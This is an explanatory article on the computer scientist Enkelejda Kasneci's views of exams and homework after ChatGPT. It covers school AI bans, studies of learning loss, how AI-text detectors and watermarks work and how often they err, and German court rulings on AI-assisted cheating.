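# Enkelejda Kasneci on exams, homework and academic integrity after ChatGPT

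## Who is Enkelejda Kasneci, and what has she published or said about exams?

Enkelejda Kasneci (born 1981) is a computer scientist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where she holds the Chair for Human-Centered Technologies for Learning and directs the TUM Center for Educational Technologies. She is the lead author of *ChatGPT for good?* (2023), a paper on the potential benefits and risks of language models for schools and universities. Its first version appeared in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (LLM). An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT could produce a passable school essay in seconds, which unsettled teachers who set essays as homework, and German newspapers, broadcasters and education magazines interviewed Kasneci.

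Kasneci came to the subject from engineering. Her official career page at TUM lists a master's degree in computer science from Stuttgart and a doctorate in the same field from Tübingen in 2013. She stayed at Tübingen until 2022, first on a fellowship, then as assistant professor of Perception Engineering, and from 2019 as professor of Human-Computer Interaction. Her research there covered eye tracking, virtual reality, and software that estimates from classroom video how engaged pupils appear to be.

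TUM appointed her to a distinguished professorship in 2022 and founded her present chair that same year. The chair belongs to the university's School of Social Sciences and Technology, and her TUM profile also lists an affiliation with its computing school. In December 2024 the university awarded its highest scientific honour, the Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Medal, to Kasneci and the psychologist Tina Seidel for setting up the Center for Educational Technologies. By then more than 100,000 people had used the pair's tools, according to her chair's news page (2026).

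Kasneci writes about essays and AI, and she also builds software for essay writing. *Between Hype and Reality* (2026), from the TUM Center for Educational Technologies, includes two of her projects: PEER, a free web application that gives students guided feedback on their essays, and SARAkids, which tracks children's eyes as they read and offers immediate help. She therefore has first-hand knowledge of what such tools can do for practice, but she also has a stake in the matter, since the centre she directs exists to develop educational technology.

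### The 2023 paper

Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues posted the preprint on 30 January 2023 and labelled it "A Position Paper". In April, the journal *Learning and Individual Differences* published a revised version, in which the authors call it a "commentary". Both versions list the same 23 authors. Thirteen, including Enkelejda Kasneci, worked at TUM, nine at Munich's Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität, and one, Gjergji Kasneci, at Tübingen. Their fields included computer science, data science, education and the social sciences.

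Both versions first describe uses for language models, grouped by who would benefit: primary pupils, secondary pupils, university students, people with disabilities, and teachers. They then review studies by other researchers, going back to 2018. Neither version reports an experiment. The journal version then lists twelve challenges, with a proposed remedy for each. To reduce the risk that learners rely too heavily on a model, for instance, the authors recommend teaching them its limits and having them check its output against books and other sources. The authors did not test these remedies in classrooms, and they offer them only as something that "could serve as a starting point".

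The paper contains little theory of exams, and none of its twelve challenges is specifically about them. Assessment comes up mainly in two places: a paragraph suggesting that teachers use language models to semi-automate grading and check for plagiarism, and the sixth challenge, which covers the difficulty of telling a model's answers from a student's and briefly mentions software meant to do so.

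Kasneci and colleagues write that the commentary "reflects the optimism of the authors" and call the risks "manageable", provided that schools meet strict privacy requirements and keep people in charge. In a short section on "unknown unknowns", added for the journal, they say the models "cannot replace the teacher" and concede that much about using them well in teaching is still uncertain.

The journal version ends with a contribution statement that credits Enkelejda and Gjergji Kasneci with the concept, methodology and original draft, and the other 21 authors with reviewing and editing. She therefore had far more to do with the text than a place on a long author list would normally imply, but the statement doesn't show which of the two wrote which parts. She helped write the paper's claims and publicly endorsed them, but it is fairer to cite them as the joint position of "Kasneci and colleagues",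 even though press coverage tends to name only her.

In her interviews, Kasneci answers for herself, though much of the content in the earliest one is the group's. TUM's *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023) introduces her as the coordinator of the paper, and she gives most of her answers as "we" ("we think", "we're convinced", "we advise").

### New York's ban and her reply

That interview opened with a question about New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States and had blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its release. Government Technology dates the block to December 2022, after schools had asked for it. Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks* reports that the department confirmed it on 3 January 2023. A spokesperson cited "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about the safety and accuracy of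 the chatbot's answers, and added that quick answers do not build critical thinking.

The block applied only to the department's own devices and networks. Students could still use ChatGPT on a phone or a home computer, and schools that wanted to study the technology could request access. In "ChatGPT for good?", Kasneci and colleagues attribute the ban to the growing difficulty of telling machine-written from human-written text. Teachers certainly feared cheating, but the department's spokesperson gave learning, safety and accuracy as the reasons.

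When asked whether New York had taken the right course, Kasneci replied, "We think it's the wrong way. It's also the easy way out." The German original, TUM's *ChatGPT kann zu mehr Bildungsgerechtigkeit führen* (2023), published a day earlier, on 6 February, has the slightly milder "einen zu bequemen Weg" (too comfortable a way). Her first reason was that the tools exist, will improve and will not go away, so people have to learn to use them constructively. Her second was that they could help people whom education has served badly, including those in countries with weak school systems and those who have trouble expressing themselves in writing, for example because of a disability.

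New York changed course within months. David Banks (2023), the head of the city's schools, wrote in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* on 18 May 2023 that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers. He promised teachers resources and a toolkit for classroom discussions of AI. Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023) reported the same day that the city had lifted the ban, but Banks called the initial caution justified and pointed out that the restriction had never prohibited use entirely.

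Banks gave reasons similar to Kasneci's, that students will work in a world with this technology and that its benefits should reach everyone. The reversal fits her prediction that there was no going back. But it is weak evidence that she was right about learning, because Banks cited no measured results. He relied on conversations with teachers and technology companies and on the example of one middle school in Queens.

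Three years later, New York City changed course again and announced a one-year moratorium on students' own use of generative AI, from the classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrolment. High schools may run five supervised pilots with at most 50,000 students in total, and every high school student takes two 45-minute lessons on how AI works and where it fails. Los Angeles has followed much the same path. It imposed a ban in December 2022, was reconsidering it by August 2023, and introduced new restrictions in September 2026 (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026).

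The new policy sorts students by age, whereas the 2023 block treated all ages alike. It also exempts assistive technology for students with disabilities, a group Kasneci had in mind when she objected in 2023. The policy mainly responds to the concern that generative AI makes it easier for students "to bypass thinking they need to do themselves", as Samuels (2026) writes in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*. Kasneci has come to share some of that concern, and in her 2026 interview with the magazine *didacta* she advised learners to build basic skills before turning to AI. She and the city still differ in practice on young children. A project under her scientific leadership, which her chair's news page announced in March 2025, teaches socially disadvantaged children to use AI responsibly from third grade. An advisory coalition is due to publish the first official assessment of New York's approach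 in April 2027.

### One essay, two purposes

Blocking ChatGPT on school networks doesn't stop students from using it for essays they write at home, and most of the argument over ChatGPT and exams is about such work. A few terms from the study of assessment help clarify the argument, and a single assignment can illustrate them all.

Suppose a history teacher gives a class of sixteen-year-olds a week to write a thousand words at home on whether railways caused Britain's industrial growth or merely followed it. This work is unsupervised because no invigilator is present and the teacher sees only what the students hand in. Homework, term papers and university theses are all unsupervised work, whether or not they are graded.

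In October the essay is for practice, and no mark goes on record. The teacher notes in the margin that one student lists facts about track mileage without explaining what they prove, and asks for a second draft. Checking work to help the student improve is called formative assessment, and feedback from a tool such as PEER is also formative.

In December the teacher sets a similar essay, again at home, but this time the mark makes up a third of the term's grade. This is summative assessment because its purpose is to certify what the student can do. The task has hardly changed, but the school, and later perhaps a university or an employer, will use the result differently.

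That use raises the question of validity, the degree to which a result supports the conclusion people draw from it. A reader of the school report who sees a high mark from December concludes that the student can argue a case from sources. The teacher marked only the text, so this conclusion depends on the assumption that the student did the work. If ChatGPT wrote the essay, the mark may be an accurate judgement of the essay but is not evidence of what the student can do.

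A student who hands in a chatbot's draft in October loses the practice, and the teacher spends an evening correcting text the student didn't write, but nobody has certified anything. If the student does the same in December, the school certifies an ability it has not observed. A rule that makes sense for one of these essays may be pointless or harmful for the other, so advice on "homework" is hard to assess unless it specifies which kind of essay it covers.

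The teacher could replace the December essay with a two-hour supervised exam, on paper or on a computer without internet access, or with a conversation in which the student defends the argument aloud. The school would then have much better grounds for believing that the work is the student's own. But it would be measuring something slightly different, because two hours of writing from memory give little evidence that a student can track down sources or rebuild a weak argument after a few days' thought.

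In the German version of the TUM interview, Kasneci uses the word *Prüfungsleistung*, which can cover any work a student submits for assessment, including term papers. The English version uses "exam", which most readers will take to mean a supervised test in an exam hall.

### Her statements on assessment, 2023 to 2026

Four of the six items below date from the first four months of 2023, when schools had barely begun to respond to ChatGPT.

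- 30 January 2023: the preprint of "ChatGPT for Good?". Joint, with 22 co-authors. It includes the passage on telling students' answers from a model's.
- 6 February 2023, in English on 7 February: the TUM interview. Hers alone in wording, though she speaks mostly as "we". She comments on homework and on the quality of an exam that a program can complete.
- March 2023: slides by Krusche and Kasneci (2023), in *ChatGPT*. Joint, with Stephan Krusche, a TUM colleague who also signed the paper. One slide deals with effects on exams and puts forward a thesis about what a good exam is.
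- April 2023: the journal version of "ChatGPT for good?". Joint, with the same 22 co-authors and the same passage on students' and models' answers.
- 10–11 November 2025: a panel on AI in academic education at a symposium in Munich, with experts from the Harvard Graduate School of Education and University College London. A joint discussion, with no joint text. Its topics included academic integrity and new teaching formats.
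- 2026: the interview in *didacta*, issue 02/2026. Hers alone; her own centre published an English summary. She discusses homework, assessment and the danger that students skip steps in learning.

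## What does it say about homework or an exam if ChatGPT can do it?

Kasneci first linked ChatGPT to the quality of exams in reply to a pointed remark in a February 2023 interview with TUM. She had just said that AI might one day help teachers mark schoolwork, and the interviewer added that students would have had a machine write that work to get a better grade.

Kasneci conceded that nobody can rule out that a student had a written homework task done for them. She compared this worry to the earlier fear that Wikipedia would lead pupils to copy most of their schoolwork from the internet. If a text program can do an assessed task, she argued, "sagt das auch einiges über die Qualität der Prüfung aus" (that also tells us quite a bit about the quality of the exam). She said teachers then have to ask which methods they use and how far they teach critical thinking and problem-solving.

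A month later Krusche and Kasneci put a stronger version on a slide: "Eine gute Prüfung kann nicht von ChatGPT bestanden werden" (a good exam cannot be passed by ChatGPT). By this standard, any exam ChatGPT can pass is not a good one, whereas in the interview a machine's success only counted against an exam to some degree. They labelled the sentence a thesis and closed with questions for the audience, so they may have meant to provoke, but it is still the clearest form of the argument.

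### Times tables and first essays

A pocket calculator can multiply six by seven, but teachers still set such sums because a child who has to stop and work them out will struggle with long division later. Ten sums done in class without a calculator also show fairly accurately whether the child knows the tables. Cheap calculators changed neither of these things, but they made ten correct sums done at home much less informative.

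Much the same is true of a first essay. A twelve-year-old's essay for or against school uniforms will be worse than ChatGPT's, but writing it is useful because the child has to find a reason, notice that it doesn't support the claim, and try another.

A machine's success at a task shows, by itself, only what the machine can do. Whether it also reflects badly on the task depends on what "quality" means. Kasneci's remark could mean at least three things: that the task is bad for learning, that its result is bad evidence when nobody supervises the student, or that it tests the wrong skill.

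Her argument best supports the complaint about evidence. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Some, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Graders rated the essays of students who had ChatGPT do the writing 1.5 standard deviations above those of the group without AI, roughly the gap between the middle of a class and its top tenth. A week later, everyone wrote a second essay without help, and the advantage was gone. Only a handful of students had ChatGPT do the writing, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a teacher who had seen only their first essays would have badly misjudged them.

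Grades at a large American university follow the pattern one would expect if this is common. According to Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026), the researcher Igor Chirikov found more grade inflation in classes that give homework more weight than in-class exams, while grades in sculpture and lab-based courses stayed flat. That is a correlation at one university, and top grades had been rising there since the early 2000s. But in all these cases the problem is the conditions under which students answer, and the same question can still be a good one in a supervised room.

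Anyone who concludes that a task tests the wrong skill because ChatGPT can do it is assuming that people no longer need to learn what a machine can do. Kasneci leaned that way in her follow-up about critical thinking, but she didn't defend the assumption. A later paper by Küchemann, Avila and colleagues, *On opportunities and challenges of large multimodal foundation models in education* (2025), has Kasneci among its 20 authors. It leaves teachers and educational leaders to decide which skills should stay in the curriculum and which schools can reduce or drop.

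Kasneci's TUM colleagues Pretschner and Heckmann (2025), a software engineer and a law professor, ask in the German magazine *Forschung & Lehre* whether computer science students still need to learn programming if machines keep getting better at it. They think so, because a person must take responsibility for the code in any demanding or critical application, and only someone who can program can judge it. They add that this matters less for a simple website, where anyone can check fairly easily whether it works. People may therefore still need a skill that a machine has acquired so that they can check the machine's work.

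As for learning, the inference fails. A sum or an essay trains whoever does it, whatever else could have done it.

The slides suggest a better version of Kasneci's argument without spelling it out. Krusche and Kasneci listed among ChatGPT's limits that it doesn't understand the essence of a question and has no knowledge of the world. If a program without understanding passes an exam, perhaps the exam doesn't measure understanding. That is a fair criticism of questions that reward fluent paraphrase of the textbook, and it was fair long before 2022, but it doesn't hold for exams in general. An arithmetic test shows what a child understands, even though a calculator could pass it without understanding, because the child can't get the answers the way the calculator does. Similarly, a student in an exam hall can't answer from statistical patterns in a large part of the internet, as ChatGPT does.

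### Copying from Wikipedia

Kasneci said the lesson from the comparison with Wikipedia is that schools must still teach children, from primary school on, not to rely on a single website, to check information and to back it up with sources. This is good advice for dealing with false information, but the interviewer had asked about grades that students hadn't earned, and a pupil can check every fact in an essay that ChatGPT wrote without having written any of it.

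The comparison with Wikipedia is weakest on detection. A teacher can find the source of text copied from Wikipedia by typing a sentence into a search engine, but a chatbot composes new text for each request. In the Middlebury experiment, access to ChatGPT raised the share of essay text that a commercial detector classified as AI-written by 22 percentage points. The same company's plagiarism checker, which compares sentences with pages on the open web, found almost no matches in essays written with or without access. Searching for a source therefore doesn't expose AI-written text, and proving AI use by other means is much harder.

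A Wikipedia article also seldom answers the question the teacher set. A student who copies from one on railways must at least choose the relevant paragraphs and adapt them to the claim about industrial growth. With ChatGPT, the student can enter the teacher's exact wording and ask for an answer of a given length, written for a given school year. Even the advice about sources has become harder to follow because, as Küchemann and colleagues point out, language models blend so much material that it is hard to trace where a particular statement came from.

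The example of Wikipedia still helps show that schools can live with a tool they once feared, but it gives no reason to think that grades on unsupervised essays will keep their meaning.

### Exams that ChatGPT passes

Krusche and Kasneci's thesis about good exams already had a problem when they presented it. An early slide links to a news report about ChatGPT and a law exam in Minnesota. In "ChatGPT for good?", Kasneci and colleagues had also cited a study in which ChatGPT, without special training, performed at or near the pass mark of the United States Medical Licensing Exam. They presented this as a sign that language models might help to train doctors and did not count it against the exam.

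In March 2023, teachers could still hope to design questions around ChatGPT's weaknesses. The slides describe it as limited to text, "(noch) nicht" (not yet) connected to the internet, trained on data up to 2021 and unreliable about references. A teacher could have included a diagram in the question or asked about last month's election. By 2025, Küchemann and colleagues described models that search the internet and work with speech, images, handwriting and equations. They report that one of these models had already scored about as well as high school students on physics tasks with line graphs.

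Scores on university material also rose quickly. For *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, researchers collected questions from 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in the same month as the slides, answered 65.8 percent correctly on average. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, set problems based on undergraduate exams at University College London and marked the answers by hand. In late 2024, the weakest model they tried scored 56 percent in electromagnetism. A year later, the best models scored close to full marks and could also read the diagrams.

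Results on real exams are similar. In 2025, professors at the University of Maryland's law school graded answers by OpenAI's o3 model on the same curve as their students', and the model earned grades from A+ to B. ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* reports that a newer model did not do noticeably better a year later, perhaps because o3's grades had left little room for improvement. In spring 2026, a Tokyo company had ChatGPT sit the University of Tokyo's entrance exams, where it scored higher than any human candidate, according to Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026).

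Some gaps in what the models can do lasted longer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 80 percent on 433 real exam questions, and every model tested lost many marks on questions with figures. These models were slightly older than the ones that handled diagrams in London. A lecturer who relies on such a gap has to check every few months whether it still exists.

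The thesis can't be right if taken literally, because it would mean that most written exams are now bad. The University of Tokyo, for example, uses its entrance exam to rank applicants. A chatbot's top score doesn't change the applicants' order, so the exam still separates strong applicants from weak ones as well as it did before.

The thesis is still defensible on two narrower readings. The first is that a good exam is one ChatGPT cannot pass *on the student's behalf*. A paper meets that standard if students sit it under supervision without devices, however well a model would do on it, but not if they take it home. "Good" then describes the arrangements more than the questions, which brings the thesis back to the point about evidence. The second reading treats the thesis as a check for teachers, who would run an assignment through a current model before setting it as graded homework and,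 if the model did well, not read much into the marks. This check would flag many assignments. Entrepreneur UK's *MIT report says AI can now complete most university assignments* describes a report at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that recommends a review of most of the university's courses.

A third possibility is to examine skills that a written exam hardly tests, such as collaboration and communication, both of which the slide lists. That would change what the exam measures, and a university would need a better reason to do so than a chatbot's score.

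### What students lose when ChatGPT does the work

As early as 2023, Kasneci and colleagues warned in "ChatGPT for good?" that getting information without effort could harm learners' critical thinking and problem-solving, because it can "amplify laziness" and weaken their wish to investigate for themselves.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested a similar worry on nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. According to The Hechinger Report, teachers first went over a maths topic with the whole class. Students then practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a tutor version built to give hints and hold back the solution, or without AI. The researchers had assigned classes to these three groups at random. Afterwards all students took a test without help. There were four such 90-minute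 sessions, each on a different topic.

During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48 percent over the group without AI, and the tutor version raised them by 127 percent. On the test, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutor version largely removed this loss. The experiment covers short sessions in one subject, with a test straight afterwards, so it can't show what happens to essay writing over a school year.

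In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils in nine subjects for up to 30 months. After pupils began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and the time they spent per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their marks in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20 percent. The pupils were not randomly assigned to use AI, so if those who took it up were already losing interest in school, some of the estimated drop would be due to that rather than to AI. Still, the losses were concentrated among the four-fifths of users who finished their homework suspiciously fast with high scores. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else lost little.

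Other trials have found gains. At Middlebury, students with access to ChatGPT scored 7 percentage points higher on a knowledge test taken without it, and part of the lead seemed to remain a week later. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found a modest average benefit. But most students in their own experiment used the full 35 minutes, and access to AI didn't noticeably shorten their work, whereas most of the Chinese pupils who used AI apparently rushed through their homework. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that lecturers had built for their own courses raised results by about a third of a standard deviation on AI-proof exams, which were mostly supervised and on paper. The warning in "ChatGPT for good?" therefore applies to students who let AI do the work, and much less to those who ask it for explanations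 and then do the work themselves.

Pretschner and Heckmann base their view of homework on that distinction. They agree with Kasneci that bans are unrealistic, but they hold that homework is valuable because it is demanding. They illustrate this with a computer science assignment that takes ten hours, seven of which go on approaches that turn out to be useless. The hours are illustrative, not measured. They argue that the learning often happens in those seven hours, when students find out which strategies fail and build up stamina. They say the same of term papers, whose purpose is the independent work and not the finished text. On this view, it hardly matters that ChatGPT can do the assignment in a minute, because students would lose what they learn in those seven hours if a department dropped it.

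There is also some evidence that AI help reduces persistence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, about half of them with GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. The people who had had access to it did worse on these and gave up sooner.

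Pretschner and Heckmann go further and want students to use even "Socratic" tutors, which ask questions and give hints, only sparingly for homework. The results for such tutors are mixed. Bastani's tutor version prevented most of the harm but didn't lift test scores above those of students without AI. In a trial with 275 programming students that Krusche helped to run (TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, 2026), a hint-giving tutor improved exercise scores and motivation but not understanding. But the lecturers at the 19 universities got better exam results with tools they had designed themselves. A general rule against AI help with homework would therefore probably give up some gains.

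## Can software show that a student's text was written by AI?

A teacher who suspects that ChatGPT wrote a graded essay can run the text through an AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote it. Kasneci and colleagues thought such programs would help but would not settle the question. "ChatGPT for good?" (section 4.6) describes telling machine text from human text as "increasingly difficult". They expect tools such as GPTZero, then new, to provide "additional support", and they mention watermarking as a more advanced technique. In the long run, they believe, the key will be curricula that encourage creative and evidence-based use of language models. They recommend support for such curricula and more research on telling the two kinds of text apart.

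The section contains no error rates, so a teacher could not tell from it how much support to expect. OpenAI soon withdrew its own detector because it was too inaccurate, as Ardito recalls in *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023).

### Perplexity

GPTZero relied on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a particular language model. The model goes through the text and gives a probability for each word that actually comes next. If a text has n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

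perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

The opening "The railways reduced the" could continue with "cost of transport" or "loneliness of farms". In an example with invented probabilities, a model might give "cost" a probability of 1/4, "of" 1/2 and "transport" 1/8. Multiplied together, these give the phrase a probability of 1/64. Its perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the phrase is about as hard to predict as three draws from four equally likely words. For "loneliness of farms", word probabilities of 1/400, 1/2 and 1/10 give a phrase probability of 1/8,000 and a perplexity of 20.

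Perplexity is low when a language model predicts the words of a text well. AI text tends to have low perplexity because language models write by picking likely words, so a detector counts a low value as a sign of AI. Kasneci and colleagues say perplexity "hints at generalization capabilities" of whoever wrote the text, which is misleading because it does not measure the writer's ability.

People write predictable prose too. Ardito notes that news reports in July 2023 described detectors that had flagged the US Constitution, which appears many times in language models' training data. Students writing in a second language may run a similar risk because they tend to use standard sentence patterns. For example, a student who has memorised the phrase "there are advantages and disadvantages" writes something close to what a model would predict.

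Studies disagree on whether detectors are biased against non-native writers of English. Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that several detectors wrongly flagged these writers more often, but their sample was small and the texts were short. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites larger studies, co-written by Hao, in which carefully built detectors showed no such bias. A university would therefore have to check the detector it uses.

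### Watermarks

A detector based on perplexity has to infer the author from the style, whereas a watermark is a signal that the company running the model deliberately puts into the text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues, cited in section 4.6, proposed the best-known scheme in 2023.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before the model picks each token, the scheme uses the preceding one to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens a little, so the model picks them more often. The model can still pick a red token when it is the only continuation that makes sense. Anyone who knows the rule for splitting the vocabulary can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

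A person who has never seen the lists will hit green tokens only at the rate of chance. If T is the number of tokens, γ the green share of the vocabulary and G the number of green tokens found, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 80 of the tokens are green. Chance alone would give about 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The excess of 30 gives a z-score of about 4.9, which only a few unmarked texts in a million would reach. A short answer gives much weaker evidence, since 50 tokens with the same 40 percent green would give a z-score of about 2.4.

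Kasneci and colleagues describe watermarking more loosely, as a bias towards terms "rather unlikely to be jointly used by humans". In the green-list scheme, each word can be ordinary, and only the total number of green-list words is improbable. A teacher could instead take their description to mean odd word combinations that a careful reader might notice.

The watermark test works only if the model's provider applies the watermark. If a student uses a model without one, the count stays near 50 and z near zero, as they would for an essay the student wrote, so a missing watermark doesn't show that the work is the student's own. Hao adds that editing or paraphrasing can erase the signal and that nobody can retrofit it to open-source models, which anyone can run without the developer's involvement. Schools can't fix this themselves. Ardito pointed out in 2023 that unmarked models were already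 in circulation and that developers could not recall them all.

### How many flags are wrong

Without a watermark, a school has to rely on detectors, which miss some AI-written texts and label some human texts as AI-written (false positives).

Suppose a university receives 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, and uses a detector that catches 80 percent of the AI essays and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others. It would correctly flag 80 essays, miss 20 and wrongly flag 18. Nearly one in five flagged essays would be a student's own work, even with an error rate of only 2 percent. If AI wrote only 20 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would correctly flag 16 and wrongly flag about 20, so most of its flags would be wrong.

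The risk also adds up over a degree. Ardito calculates that if a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written essays, a student who honestly writes 70 essays has a 50.5 percent chance of at least one false flag. This assumes that errors on different essays are independent. In practice, a detector might repeatedly flag a few students with a very regular style and never flag most others, so fewer students would be affected, but those few much more severely.

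A seller's error rate holds for the texts on which the seller measured it. Hao tested how well a detector trained on one model's essays works on another's, using two essay questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a graduate school admission test. Seven OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, each wrote 400 essays. For each model, Hao trained a detector on 300 of its essays and 100 human essays, then tested it on essays from all seven models. The score was the probability that a detector ranks a random AI essay as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

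Every detector did well on the model it had trained on. Detectors trained on GPT-4 or one of four related models also recognised essays from the others in that group, with scores above 0.8 and often above 0.9. But they did poorly on GPT-5 and o4-mini, and detectors trained on those two did poorly on the older models. A detector trained on essays from all seven did very well on each of them. A developer can therefore keep a detector accurate by collecting essays from each new model, but one that a school buys in September may be less accurate by spring. Hao's test used only 100 human essays, too few to measure accurately the low false-positive rates that matter when a student's degree is at stake.

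Moving to another language can reduce detectors' accuracy far more. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) compared 3,811 Kazakh passages from before ChatGPT's release with text from nine generators. Among five free detectors trained on English, one flagged 81.4 percent of the human passages and another 59.3 percent. A third flagged neither human nor machine text. When Ozaman reset the detectors' thresholds to allow about 1 percent false positives, none caught more than 1.3 percent of the machine text.

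Ozaman then built a detector for Kazakh that wrongly flagged 0.9 percent of human passages. It caught 85.2 percent of machine text from the generators it had trained on, but only 61.3 percent from two models made in Kazakhstan. These figures probably overstate the detector's accuracy somewhat, because Ozaman chose the settings after seeing test results. One detector trained on the Kazakh data flagged 7.6 percent of full-length human passages but 24.4 percent of 50-word excerpts.

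German appears to be better supported than Kazakh. Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, lists German among the seven languages its AI detector supports, and Ozaman did not test Turnitin. But the listing doesn't establish how often the detector mistakes students' own writing for AI text. A German university needs that false-positive rate for German essays by students like its own, and figures for English are a poor substitute.

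### Why use detectors at all?

Teachers without a detector still form suspicions, and studies that Ardito cites found that people overrate their ability to spot AI text. These suspicions also produce false positives, usually at a rate nobody has measured. Asking ChatGPT whether it wrote an essay is unreliable too, as Hao reports high rates of both false positives and false negatives. A detector with a known error rate can be a fairer starting point than either.

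Hao's case for detectors is strongest for large standardised tests. The questions are fixed, thousands of candidates have answered them under observation, and the testing organisation can measure how often its detector would wrongly flag their answers as AI-written. It can also have a model write about 200 essays on each question and check candidates' submissions for long overlaps with them. Hao, who works for ETS, the organisation behind the GRE, compares banning detectors to banning cars because of accidents, and recommends safeguards instead.

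The comparison works less well for a thesis or term paper. Each student may have a different topic and several weeks to write, and there is no archive of human answers to the same question. Hao concedes that accurate detection in such open settings is an unsolved problem. Detectors work best in exams, where an invigilator already watches the candidates, and are least reliable for the work that worries universities most.

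Even a correct flag may not show whether the ideas in a text are the student's own. Ardito imagines a student who writes an original draft and lets a language model improve the wording. A detector may give the final version a high score, although the ideas and the argument are hers. Hao agrees that no generally applicable method can reliably identify texts that mix human and machine writing. Unlike a plagiarism report, which links to the copied source, a detector's score gives the student and the examiner nothing to check.

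A flag can still add to other evidence. Suppose examiners check the 98 flagged essays from the example for a second sign that appears in half of AI essays but in only one honest essay in twenty. If the sign is unrelated to what triggered the flag, about 40 AI essays and one honest one will have it. A second detector would help less if it also relied on perplexity, because the same plain style could cause both to flag an honest essay.

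### What a German university has to prove

German courts have similarly held that the examining authority bears the burden of proof, so the student wins if the facts remain unclear. The education lawyer Schwarz (2026), in *KI in Prüfungen*, quotes a 2024 judgment to this effect from Lower Saxony's higher administrative court.

The authority can prove cheating more easily with prima facie proof (*Anscheinsbeweis*). The Federal Administrative Court restated the two conditions for this in January 2025. First, the facts must be typical, so that general experience justifies concluding that the student cheated. Second, nothing in the individual case may make another explanation seriously possible. In a 1984 case, an exam paper partly matched the examiners' confidential model answer word for word and followed its structure. The judges could compare the two documents, but a chatbot usually leaves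 no second document to compare.

In August 2023, Kasneci's own university, TUM, excluded an applicant from a master's programme for attempted deception over an essay (Verwaltungsgericht München, 2023). Munich's administrative court sided with TUM. *KI-Einsatz in Prüfungen* (Schlotfeldt and Brelle, 2026) reports that the court relied on the essay's flawless English, its dense and unbroken structure, and its quality, which was far above that of the applicant's earlier essay. Schlotfeldt and Brelle doubt the comparison with the earlier essay, because any piece of work is a snapshot and students don't have to explain why they have improved.

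Software played a larger part in a second Munich case. The passages it marked as suspicious were much more polished than the rest of the text, which contained repetitions and grammatical mistakes. The applicant objected that another detector had found nothing and that uneven quality is normal in human writing, but he lost too (Verwaltungsgericht München, 2024). The software gave the "additional support" that Kasneci and colleagues had hoped for by pointing examiners to passages they could compare. But the two decisions together are uncomfortable for honest students, because both flawless and flawed prose have now counted against an applicant.

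On 25 February 2026 the administrative court in Kassel ruled on a bachelor's thesis in computer science and a master's student's term paper in administrative law. It upheld both students' fails and their exclusion from any resit. According to Schlotfeldt and Brelle, the court held that unauthorised help is treated the same whether it comes from a person or a machine, and that students must disclose text they generate with AI. An exception may apply where the exam regulations expressly allow AI. Brandstädter reports in *Regeln für Hochschulprüfungen* (2026) that few German universities have clear rules on this, so many students have none to look up.

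Schlotfeldt and Brelle list no detector score among the evidence from Kassel. The texts contained repeated summaries and repeated praise for neutral technical matters. The students could explain conspicuously less orally than they had written. One of them had serious trouble understanding the task, then produced a nearly complete piece of work remarkably fast. The stylistic signs are the weakest evidence, because students padded essays with praise and summaries long before ChatGPT. The gap between written and oral knowledge is stronger evidence, though nerves can account for some of it.

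A single undeclared use of generative AI is enough to count as cheating, according to Acurio, a company that quotes the judgment on its blog. Detectors perform worst on such small contributions, so the rule covers a lot of conduct that software can't prove. The master's student's case is final, but Schwarz reports that by June 2026 the computer science student's case was on appeal at Hesse's higher administrative court, so the reasoning may still change.

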